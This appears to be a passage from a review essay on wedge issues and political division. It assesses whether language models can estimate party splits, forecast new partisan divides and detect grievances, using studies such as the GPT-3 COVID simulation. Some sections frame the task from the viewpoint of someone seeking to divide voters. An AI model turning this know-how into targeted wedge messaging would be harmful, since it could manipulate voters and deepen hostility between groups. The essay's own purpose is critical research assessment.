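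Hillygus and Shields estimate that 60 per cent of American partisans disagree with their party on at least one personally important issue. If about 10 per cent of the electorate is independent, then 0.6 × 90 + 10, or 64 per cent, is open to persuasion on some issue. Researchers who study swing voters estimate the persuadable share at slightly less than 25 per cent. The 64 per cent includes everyone who has a reason to defect, like the 165 supporters of A who want the water plan, but far fewer people would actually defect.

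A Voter Study Group analysis of cross-pressured voters found that 19 per cent of the American electorate leaned left on economics and right on immigration, while 8 per cent leaned right on economics and left on immigration. These figures suggest that the Democrats' economic supporters were more exposed to a wedge on immigration than the Republicans' were.

Good Authority's review of the book praised its theory but asked whether campaigns win defectors or mainly reinforce loyalty, since targeted messages can do both. It also noted that getting partisans to defect is hard in a polarised country. Cross-pressured voters may abstain instead of switching. For a rival party, an abstention is worth half as much as a defection, because the other side loses a vote but the rival doesn't gain one.

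### Wedge issues with many parties

Where parties govern in coalitions, an opposition party has reason to be careful about splitting a party it may need as a partner after the next election. Van de Wardt and colleagues therefore expected wedge issues to appeal mostly to challengers, which they define as parties that have not been in government since 1945.

They define a wedge issue as one that doesn't fit the main left–right dimension and could split a governing party or coalition. European integration meets both conditions. The far left and the far right tend to oppose it, while the centre supports it. Conservative and right-wing liberal parties tended to like the common market but dislike giving other powers to European institutions. Socialists feared that the market would undermine national protections, but hoped that political union would let Europe regulate labour markets.

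The study used expert surveys on 215 parties in 14 Western European countries between 1984 and 2010. Experts rated, from 1 to 4, how important European integration was in each party's public stance and, from 0 to 6, how much the party's activists disagreed with its leaders about it. When dissent inside governing parties was one point higher, challengers gave the issue 0.2 points more importance. For opposition parties that had governed before, the increase was only 0.06, and it depended on which countries and parties were in the sample. Opposition parties didn't respond to disagreements between coalition partners.

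When governing parties were united, challengers paid less attention to Europe than the governing parties did. Challengers clearly paid more only when dissent reached about 3.9, which was rare. Van de Wardt and colleagues conclude that challengers raised the issue for strategic reasons rather than out of an inherent interest in Europe. That seems reasonable, though a challenger's campaign could also cause some of the dissent. The researchers partly address this by repeating the analysis with earlier measurements of dissent, and they reached the same conclusions.

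The study shows that parties behave as if wedge issues work, but it does not measure whether they do. It also covers only one issue, because comparable data on splits inside parties didn't exist for any other. Even experts, then, had rarely collected the data that someone looking for wedge issues needs most.

Immigration in the Netherlands seems to fit the same pattern. The mainstream parties were internally divided over it and reluctant to discuss it, which left room for Pim Fortuyn in the early 2000s and later for Geert Wilders. In Denmark, immigration was a tempting way to win votes, but the mainstream right avoided the issue while it governed with the Social Liberals, who held more liberal views on it.

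Political scientists call parties like Fortuyn's issue entrepreneurs because they promote a new or neglected issue and take a position on it that differs from the mainstream. *Issue Entrepreneurship and Multiparty Competition* (Hobolt and De Vries, 2015) extended the American theory of how issues enter politics to systems with many parties. One common explanation is that a party with poor prospects on the left–right dimension has an incentive to raise other issues. The 2014 study gives this little support, since parties further from the average voter on that dimension gave Europe very slightly less attention.

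### Measuring how divisive a proposal is

In *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022), Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues looked for divisions in ordinary people's choices instead of expert opinion. Before the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil, they built websites where people could assemble their own government programme from the candidates' proposals, 120 in France and 67 in Brazil. The sites didn't show which candidate had made each proposal. Participants approved the proposals they liked and ranked them, and in Brazil they also chose between pairs. This produced over a million comparisons from fewer than 2,000 people in France, and over 150,000 from about 750 in Brazil.

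A proposal's popularity, S, is the percentage of its comparisons that it wins. To find out how divisive proposal i is, the method takes another proposal, j, and separates the people who preferred i from those who preferred j. It calculates the popularity of i in each group, takes the difference, and then averages over every possible j:

Dᵢ = [1 / (N − 1)] Σⱼ |Sᵢ(people who chose i over j) − Sᵢ(people who chose j over i)|

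If a tax cut wins 80 per cent of its comparisons among people who prefer it to a new library, and 30 per cent among people who prefer the library, the library contributes the 50-point difference to the average. A proposal that everyone finds mildly acceptable scores low, even if it is as popular overall as one that half the country loves and half hates.

In Brazil, the most divisive proposals were to revoke the ceiling on public spending (71 points) and to expand privatisation (68). In France, the most divisive were to create an assembly to write a new constitution (54) and not to send French soldiers to Ukraine (53). The two French proposals ranked 11th and 89th in popularity, which illustrates the main finding that divisiveness and popularity are nearly unrelated. Each explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in the other in France and about 12 per cent in Brazil.

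Measuring division takes more data than measuring agreement. In the French data, 40,000 comparisons were enough for a popularity ranking that closely matched the ranking from the full sample, but a divisiveness ranking of the same quality needed about 300,000. The divisiveness ranking also changed much more when the researchers removed a single proposal. Someone looking for divisive issues in a small sample could easily pick the wrong ones. The study's sample was also unrepresentative, since participants leaned left and were highly educated, and 72 per cent of those in France were men.

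The formula doesn't use party labels, so a mapper could apply it in a country whose camps are unknown. For the same reason, it can't distinguish the tax rise from calendar reform. Adding data on people's politics helps distinguish them. Privatisation won 75 per cent of its comparisons among right-wing Brazilians and 12 per cent among left-wing ones, so it resembles the tax rise. A proposal with a high D but a small gap between left and right would be a better candidate for a wedge, but the mapper would still have to check whether it split one camp or both.

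### What models have been shown to estimate

No published study seems to test directly whether language models can find wedge issues. Such a study would have a model read a country's political texts and name the issues that would split one party but leave its rival united, and would then compare the model's answers with the views of voters or party members. The existing evidence covers the separate quantities needed to identify a wedge issue. The manifesto studies showed that models are good at estimating parties' average positions, but there is less evidence on how well they estimate splits inside parties, issue salience and issue ownership.

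*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) comes closest to testing models on internal splits. The thesis uses 8,719 choices that 267 people made on Navarrete and colleagues' Brazilian website. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with details such as their age, education and political orientation, then had the models predict the choices of the other half. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a simple rule that people on the left choose Lula's proposals and people on the right choose Bolsonaro's.

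The rule doesn't apply to a choice between two proposals from the same candidate. On these choices, the models were right between 65 and 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This may reflect patterns of division within a camp, or only which proposals are popular overall. If nearly everyone prefers a higher minimum wage to more military missions abroad, a model can learn this from the training half and predict a stranger's choice without any information about who disagrees with whom. The models were more accurate for people on the left than for conservatives. They are old and mostly small, and current models might do better.

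The thesis also simulated 138 members of the Swiss parliament, from six parties. A model turned each member's speeches and votes from 2003 to 2023 into a structured record, and a simulated lawmaker used this record to explain the member's position on proposals that later went to a popular vote. Another model wrote a short statement for each party and revised it over five rounds in response to the simulated lawmakers' comments. The thesis identified factions within each party by clustering the real lawmakers' votes, and counted a statement as covering a faction if the faction's simulated members rated it at least 3.75 out of 5 on average.

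For the Social Democrats, the generated statements covered more factions than the party's own press release on 10 of 12 proposals. They did so on 9 of 10 for the Centre party, but only 7 of 11 for the right-wing SVP. This comparison favours the generated statements, because the simulated lawmakers had five chances to correct them and none to correct the press releases. The researchers also told each simulated lawmaker how the real one had voted, so the experiment did not test whether a model could predict who would rebel.

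In a separate, more informative check, a model rated the press releases again, this time using what the same lawmakers had said in speeches about the proposals. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.54 for the Greens, 0.25 for the Centre and 0.22 for the SVP. Models can recover some of the differences of opinion within some parties, but this method reveals little about divisions within the SVP. Since a model produced both sets of ratings, agreement with the lawmakers themselves could be even lower.

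Voters are even harder to map, since most leave no record of speeches and votes. Simulating them doesn't solve the problem, because simulated partisans tend to follow the party line and, according to *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), rarely give extreme ratings. A simulation that gave every supporter of A the party's majority view would miss the wedge, because it would show 100 per cent support for the water plan in A and 95 per cent in B.

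The most relevant result on issue ownership comes from Taiwan. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a respondent's background and answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey, and had them predict the answers to 14 others. One was which party would best improve welfare. The models were right 67.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 66.3 per cent for a conventional statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same survey.

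But the language models were given the party each person supported, and most people presumably think their own party is the best at most things. Ownership matters most when a party also has a good reputation among people who don't support it, and a model that assumed people always name their own party on welfare would miss this. The survey also asked where people stood between independence and unification with China, the central division in Taiwanese politics. The language models predicted the answer correctly only 23.3 per cent of the time, against 56.1 per cent for the conventional model. The question's eleven-point scale makes exact answers harder to predict, but both methods used the same scale. Removing the models' safety training made one of them better on this question and another worse, so training to avoid sensitive subjects is at most part of the explanation.

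Salience is hard to measure partly because it is relative. Good Authority notes that an unusually hot summer may push crime down voters' list of concerns even if nothing about crime has changed. Benoit and Laver, in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, treat salience as shares that must add up to 1. If a party's scores for the economy, immigration and the environment are 8, 6 and 6, the shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Adding a fourth issue with a score of 5 lowers the first three shares to 0.32, 0.24 and 0.24, although the party cares about those issues as much as before. Rankings don't have this problem, because the order of the first three stays the same.

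Benoit and Laver tested several ways for models to estimate salience from 246 manifestos in 22 languages, including ranking issues, dividing a budget and comparing issues in pairs. The estimates were meaningful but agreed less with experts than position estimates made with the same approach. Manifestos usually state a party's positions openly but more often leave its priorities implicit. Attia and Chudziak's models also had trouble judging how much priority a party gave an issue.

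Counting sentences is an obvious alternative, but the count depends on the model. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) had three models read 23,932 sentences from manifestos for the 2024 European elections. GPT-4o classified about 4 per cent of them as environmental, Claude 23 per cent and Gemini 25 per cent. By this measure, the environment would appear about six times as important to the parties with Gemini as with GPT-4o.

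Parties' reluctance to publish awkward positions also affects salience. In van de Wardt and colleagues' data, parties with more internal dissent over Europe gave the issue less importance. If A's text doesn't mention water, its supporters may not care about water, or its leaders may be avoiding the issue because they know how much supporters care. Local newspapers, parliamentary speeches and members' own posts are more likely to show which explanation is right, but nobody seems to have tested whether a model can use them to tell.

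B's strategists could get the 55 and the 95 directly from a poll that asked about water rights and reported the answers by party. But Riker's opposition was looking for a new alternative, and there may be no polls or text on a question that nobody has raised yet.

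## Forecasting which new issues will divide people

Researchers can't easily test whether a model could predict how a society would divide over an issue that nobody has raised yet, because almost any dispute they might ask about is already in the model's training text. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) describes a study in which models that were supposed to simulate people's expectations about inflation had instead memorised official price tables and published survey results. The models gave none of the extreme answers that real people give. When the researchers made a model unlearn the figures, its accuracy on extreme answers rose from zero to 97 per cent.

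Testing a model on disputes that began after its training cut-off, the date its training text ends, avoids the problem. The model can't have memorised how those disputes turned out.

### A model from before the pandemic

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text published up to October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used this cutoff to test whether the American political division over the pandemic was already implicit in earlier writing.

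Each prompt began by describing the speaker as either a strongly conservative lifelong Republican who voted for Trump or a strongly liberal lifelong Democrat who voted for Clinton. It then stated that a new coronavirus had caused a pandemic and that there was a lot of controversy over a particular issue, such as whether masks should be mandatory. It ended with an unfinished sentence, usually something like "I believe this is a", for GPT-3 to complete. The prompts covered 49 issues in 179 wordings. GPT-3 completed each wording 500 times for each of the two speakers, producing 179,000 answers.

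A second model scored each answer by whether its meaning was closer to "good idea" or "bad idea", or used a similar pair of phrases. Kozlowski and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones did in surveys. They first tried the method on 37 questions about familiar subjects such as abortion and gun control. For 35 of them, most wordings gave the right direction. On the pandemic, GPT-3 was right in 84 per cent of cases.

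| Subject | Simulated answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting vaccinated, vaccine mandates | Liberals more favourable | Correct |
| Wearing masks, mask mandates | Liberals more favourable | Correct |
| Closing businesses, banning large gatherings | Liberals more favourable | Correct |
| Closing schools | Liberals favoured both closing them and keeping them open | Unclear |
| Proof of vaccination for flights and bars | Conservatives more favourable | Wrong |
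| Whether the virus is dangerous | Conservatives more worried | Wrong |

There were plausible reasons to expect the opposite division, though the real one may look obvious now. Research in political psychology had linked conservatism to fear of death, aversion to threats and worry about contamination. Some liberals had long distrusted vaccines as unnatural products of profit-driven companies. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats.

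To explore the reasoning behind the predictions, Kozlowski and colleagues had GPT-3 continue some of its answers with a reason, then sorted more than 4,500 of these reasons into themes. Simulated liberals who wanted the vaccine tended to cite trust in scientists and government, or the danger of the disease. Simulated conservatives who refused it tended to cite distrust of government and drug companies, or personal freedom. Worries about whether the vaccine was safe and effective came more from the simulated liberals, so GPT-3 had not simply associated conservatives with hostility to vaccines. However, the stated reasons may not be what produced the answers, just as a person's explanation of a vote may not be its real cause.

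The reasons the simulated people gave also help explain one of the wrong predictions. Some simulated conservatives feared the virus as a Chinese biological weapon, while some simulated liberals were calm because they trusted the government and scientists to deal with it. Both positions make sense given what conservatives and liberals were writing in 2019. GPT-3 also had no information about the disease, and one of its answers put the death rate at about 60 per cent. Some of the simulated fear may therefore have been about a much deadlier virus than the real one.

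### How much one crisis can show

If the 49 issues were independent, someone guessing by coin toss would get 41 or more right (about 84 per cent) roughly once in a million attempts. But the issues are far from independent, because most of them concern whether liberals or conservatives will be more cautious. Someone who tossed a coin once and gave the same answer for every issue would have an even chance of doing very well. Kozlowski and colleagues ran more elaborate statistical tests, and the result remained significant, but no test can make up for having data from only one pandemic. The result is best read as one large correct prediction, along with some smaller ones, some right and some wrong.

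GPT-3 also had to predict only the direction of the gap on masks, not whether it would be 5 points or 50. A 5-point gap would hardly be a serious division.

More importantly, the researchers supplied the issues after they had become disputes. In 2019, nobody would have known to ask about masks in shops. The researchers even described each issue as controversial in the prompts, so the experiment tested whether GPT-3 could predict who would take which side, not which issues would become disputes.

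That second task is much harder, because most new issues never divide the parties. Suppose that 200 new issues come up in the invented country in a year, and 10 of them turn into disputes between A and B. If a model flags 8 of those 10 and 10 per cent of the other 190, it has flagged 27 issues, 19 of them wrongly. A study can measure how often a model makes such errors only if it includes issues that could have become partisan but didn't, and Kozlowski and colleagues' study has none.

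They suggest training a series of models on text up to successive dates, so that researchers could repeat the test for other events. This is hard in practice because much of the text on the web carries the wrong date, older text is often of lower quality, and a model trained on one period after another tends to lose what it learned from the earlier ones. Some models of this kind now exist. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites talkie, a "vintage" language model trained on text up to 1930, which researchers could in principle question about the political conflicts of the following decade.

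### Whether politicians decide

Some political scientists have long argued that such forecasts can't work. In their view, few voters derive their opinions from deeper values. Party leaders assemble a platform by trading support among the groups they need, and loyal voters then adopt the whole package. Which side a party takes on a new issue therefore depends on its leaders' choice, which may not appear in any earlier text. The issue entrepreneurs described in the previous section, for example, take up a neglected issue because it suits them.

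If the leaders' choices about COVID-19 had been arbitrary, GPT-3 should have predicted only about half of them correctly from 2019 text. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that Donald Trump's early statements playing down the need for drastic measures may have helped set the pattern, but that they matched a tendency his supporters already had.

I think a weaker form of the objection is consistent with this result. Leaders know their supporters and have good reason to choose the side those supporters will find natural, so their choices can be predictable and still cause the division. The timing suggests they did. The earliest surveys found relatively little difference between the parties' supporters. Politicians and commentators began offering rival interpretations in January 2020, and by March there was a sizeable gap. GPT-3 predicted the direction of that gap, but the experiment doesn't show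 that it would have appeared if leaders on both sides had said the same thing.

The Ebola case suggests that ideology alone does not determine which party worries more about a disease. Republicans were more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, when a Democrat was president, but less worried about COVID-19 in 2020, when a Republican was. The two diseases differ in many ways, so the president's party may not explain the reversal. Running the COVID-19 prompts again with Hillary Clinton as president could help test whether it does. When Kozlowski and colleagues removed the speakers' preferred candidates from the prompt, the differences generally became smaller but rarely disappeared, which suggests that loyalty to a particular politician explains part of the result but not most of it.

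They also propose that a model's failures could reveal when events or leaders pushed a society off its expected course. But a wrong prediction may just be the model's mistake. The simulated conservatives supported vaccine checks in bars, and the 2019 text alone isn't enough to tell whether conservative leaders might have taken the opposite position or GPT-3 was not very good.

Someone looking for future divisions might use a model to list the positions that each side could comfortably adopt. But which of these a party adopts, and when, would depend on people whose decisions are harder to predict.

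### Reactions to messages

Predicting how people will respond to a particular message is a narrower task, and the evidence on it covers much more than one crisis. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would answer after seeing each experiment's material. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in GPT-4's training text, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

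A high correlation means that a model can identify which messages will have larger effects, but not how large the effects will be. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1, even though each prediction is four times the real effect. Errors of this kind are common. In the simulated surveys described earlier, news-style framing moved the plain simulated public more than six times as far as it moved real people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point that simulated people can give realistic survey answers without changing them realistically when something new happens.

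Someone who wants to divide people also needs to predict how a message's effect differs between groups, rather than its average effect. Suppose a message about water rights raises support for the plan by 6 points among B's supporters and lowers it by 6 points among A's. The average effect is zero, but the gap between the parties has grown by 12 points. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect depends on who receives the message. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants, they recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, and the sizes of the effects were distorted. Those experiments did not test political messages, and GPT-4 is an old model, but it was weaker on interactions, which are what matter for dividing people.

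Accuracy also depends on the subject. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested an automated system on 276 economics experiments that observed people's behaviour in real settings. It predicted 78 per cent of the outcomes correctly, but its accuracy was uneven and especially low for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the experiments were already in the literature, the system may have recalled some outcomes rather than predicted them.

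Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found a more basic problem with systems trained to predict behaviour from descriptions of experiments. These systems often learned accidental patterns, and under new conditions their predictions could be wildly wrong or even the reverse of the truth. The usual checks didn't reveal this because they test a system on cases similar to those it learned from. The finding doesn't apply directly to the method used by Hewitt and colleagues, which involved no such training. Still, it means that success with familiar kinds of message is weak evidence that a system's predictions will hold for a message on an unfamiliar issue.

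### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the COVID-19 test with a current model and a later dispute. The closest evidence comes from *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, in which Morris, Leff and Enns tried to reproduce real polls, on both old and new questions, with simulated respondents. They came within 2.1 points on approval of Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, two questions pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, the error was as large as 12.8 points. Neither newer models nor live news reduced the error, and raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced it from 6.8 points to 6.7. The report comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this conclusion.

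Pew Research Center, which also runs surveys, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported that simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same research, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated surveys exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. A forecast based on such surveys would tend to predict divisions between groups that don't exist and miss disagreement within groups.

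Instead of simulating a population, a model can reason as a human analyst would, by considering similar cases, the parties' incentives and what their leaders have said. This may produce better forecasts, and current models are good at it in general. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a July 2026 report that AI models probably now match superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Its questions concern events that have not happened yet, so models can't have memorised the answers. Someone could ask the same models whether the parties' supporters will differ by more than 20 points on a new issue in a year's time, then check the forecast against polls. The models' general record makes it likely that they would beat GPT-3, but it doesn't show by how much, or whether they could think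 of the issue themselves.

Such a record would also have to cover more than one country. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* reviews earlier work and notes that models usually predict opinion best in Western, English-speaking and richer countries. The United States is all three, and it has two large parties whose supporters already disagree about most things, so party is the obvious guess for how a new issue will divide people there. In a country with seven parties, or one where the main division is between language groups that write little online, a model would have to work out which existing division the issue would follow before it could predict who would be on each side.

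## Detecting grievances and hostility between groups

Voters in the invented country could disagree about water rights for decades without anyone getting hurt. The dispute becomes more dangerous if farmers believe the government gives their water to the towns because it doesn't care about country people. That belief is a grievance whether or not the farmers are right about the water. To detect a grievance in public text, an analyst has to identify what people resent and whom they blame, as well as which side they take.

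### Grievance and opportunity

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr traced political violence to relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. Poverty alone doesn't create this gap. People who have always been poor may expect nothing better, while people whose incomes rose for ten years and then fell may be furious, even if they are still richer than they were before the rise.

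Deprived people need a group to rebel, so the economist Frances Stewart distinguished inequality between individuals from "horizontal" inequality between groups, such as religions or regions. Suppose that half the people in the invented country earn 10 and half earn 30. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, is 0.25 wherever those people live. If both regions have an equal mix of low and high earners, the average income in each is 20. But if everyone in the uplands earns 10 and everyone in the lowlands earns 30, the uplanders share a complaint and can blame the lowlanders for it.

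Other researchers doubted that grievances explain much about why civil wars start. James Fearon and David Laitin argued in 2003 that civil wars since 1945 had broken out where conditions favoured rebels, in countries that were poor, populous, unstable or mountainous, and that ethnic and religious diversity added little to the risk. In their view, grievances are too common to explain which countries have civil wars. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler similarly found in 2004 that opportunities to finance a rebellion and recruit rebels predicted civil war better than inequality or a lack of political rights.

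Lars-Erik Cederman, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug replied in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (2013) that such studies had used the wrong measures. A national Gini coefficient would be the same in both versions of the invented country. They compared ethnic groups instead and found that those shut out of power or much poorer than the rest of the country were more likely to rebel.

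That reply is strong but not conclusive, because poverty fits both theories. Poor people cost less to recruit and have more to complain about. Cederman and his co-authors also inferred grievances from inequality instead of observing them. Public text could in principle let researchers observe them.

### Word lists

The simplest way to look for grievances is to count words associated with them. For *The Grievance Dictionary*, van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues (2020) asked 21 experts what they look for when judging whether the writer of a text will turn violent. They condensed the answers into 22 categories, including grievance, desperation and weaponry. Doctoral students suggested words for each category, software added related ones, and 2,318 people rated how well each word fitted. The main version keeps the 3,643 words with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. A text's score for each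 category is the share of its words that belong to it, so a 200-word post with three grievance words scores 1.5 per cent for grievance.

Grievance was the hardest category to measure. If a category's words all reflect the same thing, texts that use some of them should tend to use the others too. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the grievance category scored 0.15, the lowest of the 22. The researchers also compared abusive messages that people wrote to politicians with neutral essays in which the same people wrote down their thoughts. The essays scored higher on grievance than the messages did.

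The dictionary did much better at separating terrorists' manifestos from ordinary blog and forum posts, with 97 per cent accuracy. But when the researchers trained a classifier on manifestos and blogs and used it to tell posts on a white supremacist forum from ordinary forum posts, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. The classifier had apparently learned the distinctive features of manifestos, such as talk of soldiers and weapons.

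Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, point out that word lists, like the word counts used on manifestos, barely distinguish "They threatened us" from "We condemn these threats". They also found that an existing test of the dictionary was circular. The test used 2,000 Facebook sentences in five languages. Half were supposed to be a random sample, but the dictionary gave every one of them a score near zero. Annotators still found at least a slight sign of one of the 22 categories in 228 of those 1,000 sentences.

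Tian and Rizoiu then drew a random sample of 1,500 sentences, and 12.9 per cent fell into at least one category. Grievance must be rarer, because the categories also include loneliness and God.

### Trained classifiers

Unlike a word list, a trained classifier can take word order and context into account. Tian and Rizoiu compared several systems by average precision, which measures how well a system ranks the sentences that express a category above those that don't (1 is perfect):

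| | Random sample | Sentences the dictionary scored near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Classifier, sentence only | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Classifier, whole post | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Classifier trained on human labels | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3, instructions only | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Including the whole post helped most with quotations, implied grievances and complaints that ran over several sentences. Even the best system was far from perfect. Qwen3, a general language model given only instructions on what to look for, did worse than a small classifier trained for the task.

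Hostility between groups can exist without a grievance, and people can express it without rude words. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Divisive Language*, call language divisive if it attributes a political or social disagreement to the groups people belong to. One of their examples is a YouTube comment telling readers they can't be Christian and vote Democrat. It contains no insult, so a tool that looks for toxic language could easily miss it. A comment demanding a judge's removal is hostile, but it isn't divisive in this sense because it doesn't blame a group.

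The researchers collected 8.3 million comments on videos about the 2024 American presidential election, ranked them by number of replies, and trained a classifier in three stages:

1. GPT-5.2 labelled 10,000 comments using the definition, writing a short analysis of each comment before choosing a label.
2. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 9,000 of these comments and analyses. It then labelled another 990,000 comments.
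3. They trained RoBERTa, a still smaller model that is cheap to run on millions of texts, on those 990,000 labels.

To test the models, people independently labelled 400 other comments. RoBERTa got 82.7 per cent right, the same as the Llama model that had supplied its labels. When trained on only the original 9,000 comments, RoBERTa got 62.5 per cent. Llama scored 53.5 per cent with no training and 76.5 per cent when trained on labels without the written analyses, so the analyses seem to have helped.

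Because the test is small, these figures could be off by about four points either way. He and colleagues also don't report what share of the test comments were divisive, so it's hard to tell how much better the classifier is than always giving the more common answer. They state that it detects divisive comments that toxicity and sentiment tools miss. This is likely, given the definition, but they didn't run such a tool on the same comments, so how many it would have missed is unknown.

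Nor does the classifier find every grievance. "The government has let our wells run dry" expresses one, but it doesn't blame a social group.

### Twenty-two languages

Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 9*, describe a competition to detect polarization in more than 110,000 texts, mostly from social media and news sites. Programs had to decide whether a text was polarized, what kind of division it concerned (political, ethnic, religious, gender or sexual, or other), and how it expressed hostility, for example by stereotyping or dehumanising people. The organisers scored entries by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the different labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. These were the best scores in some of the languages:

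| | Polarized or not | Kind of division | Form of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Telugu | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Bengali | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| English | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Urdu | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Swahili | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.73 | 0.55 | not tested |

Most programs could tell that a text was hostile, but in seven languages even the best one scored below 0.6 at identifying the kind of division. This is a serious weakness for mapping, because someone studying Bengali posts would need to know whether the hostility was religious or political.

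Annotators often disagreed about the labels too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.39 for English and only 0.13 for Burmese. The best program nevertheless scored 0.89 on Burmese. It may have learned something about how the organisers chose the texts, which came from an older hate-speech collection.

The data can't show which societies are most divided. Annotators judged 11 per cent of the Hausa texts and 91 per cent of the Khmer ones to be polarized, but the organisers had searched for texts by keyword and, in some languages, used language models to find more polarized ones.

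*POLAR* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, also tested seven language models given instructions but no examples. The best scored 0.80 at judging whether texts were polarized in English and 0.82 in Chinese, but only 0.13 in Khmer. A program that always answered "not polarized" would score about 0.08 on the Khmer texts, so the models must have given that answer nearly every time. They may understand Khmer poorly, but the annotators may also have used an unusually broad standard for what counts as polarized. Small models trained on the annotators' labels reached 0.76.

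The models tended to call a text polarized only if it named two opposing groups. They often missed hostility when the writer named one group and left readers to infer the other, which people who share a grudge can easily do. The models tested, such as Gemma 3 and a small version of GPT-4.1, are now old, and current ones probably miss less.

### Jokes, codes and silence

One comment in the POLAR dataset is about getting a tan in Bodrum, a Turkish resort, and not having to queue at the hospital. All three annotators confidently judged it polarized, because they recognised a complaint about the privileges that immigrants supposedly enjoy. The comment doesn't mention immigrants or sound angry, so a reader has to know the complaint already to recognise it.

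Sarcasm can hide a grievance or cause a program to flag one that isn't there. Tian and Rizoiu list it among the causes of false alarms but don't report a separate score for it, so it is unclear how much their better classifiers help with it. Some writers also set out to mislead. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 filled his manifesto with irony and in-jokes that he expected outsiders to take literally.

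People who fear punishment have more reason to disguise what they mean. The political scientist James Scott described how subordinate groups criticise the powerful in private, but in public do so only through jokes, rumours and folk tales. Chinese internet users have complained about censorship by writing about "river crabs", because the phrase sounds like the Chinese word for "harmony", which officials had used to justify the censorship. A language model can recognise this code because many people have explained it in writing, but it would have much more trouble with one that a village invented last month.

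Some grievances never reach public text, even as jokes. The economist Timur Kuran called it preference falsification when people publicly support something they privately oppose, and he used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Suppose ten people all hate the government. Each will protest once enough others are protesting, and the numbers they require are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person protests alone, and nobody joins. But if one of the two people who require two others becomes slightly braver and requires only one, that person joins the first, the next person follows, and soon all ten are protesting. Beforehand, both situations produce the same public text, a single complaint, so even a perfect reader of that text couldn't tell them apart.

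### From angry words to a grievance that matters

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts in the invented country express a real grievance about water. A classifier finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 160 posts correctly and 490 wrongly, so about a quarter of the flagged posts express a real grievance. If a popular television drama about a drought then raises the false-alarm rate to 7 per cent, the number of flagged posts rises by 30 per cent. An analyst watching the total would wrongly conclude that people were getting angrier.

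Better classifiers would reduce this problem, but counting posts still can't show how many people share the grievance or how deeply they feel it. A few people write most political posts, and someone may call a change to bin collections an outrage and forget it within days, while a farmer who has lost his land may describe the loss without emotion. To measure how common and how deep the grievance is, researchers would have to ask a representative sample of people whether they think their group is treated unfairly, how much it matters to them, and what they would give up to change it. Repeating the survey would show whether the belief lasts.

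People who share a grievance may not act on it. Pera and Aiello (2025), in *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media*, built a classifier to detect expressions of participation, using comments from 42 Reddit forums about activism and rights. They kept only comments containing at least two words associated with collective action, then paid people to label a sample. Of the 269 comments that expressed participation, 202 identified a problem or proposed a solution, 44 called on others to act, 14 stated an intention to act, and 9 reported having done something.

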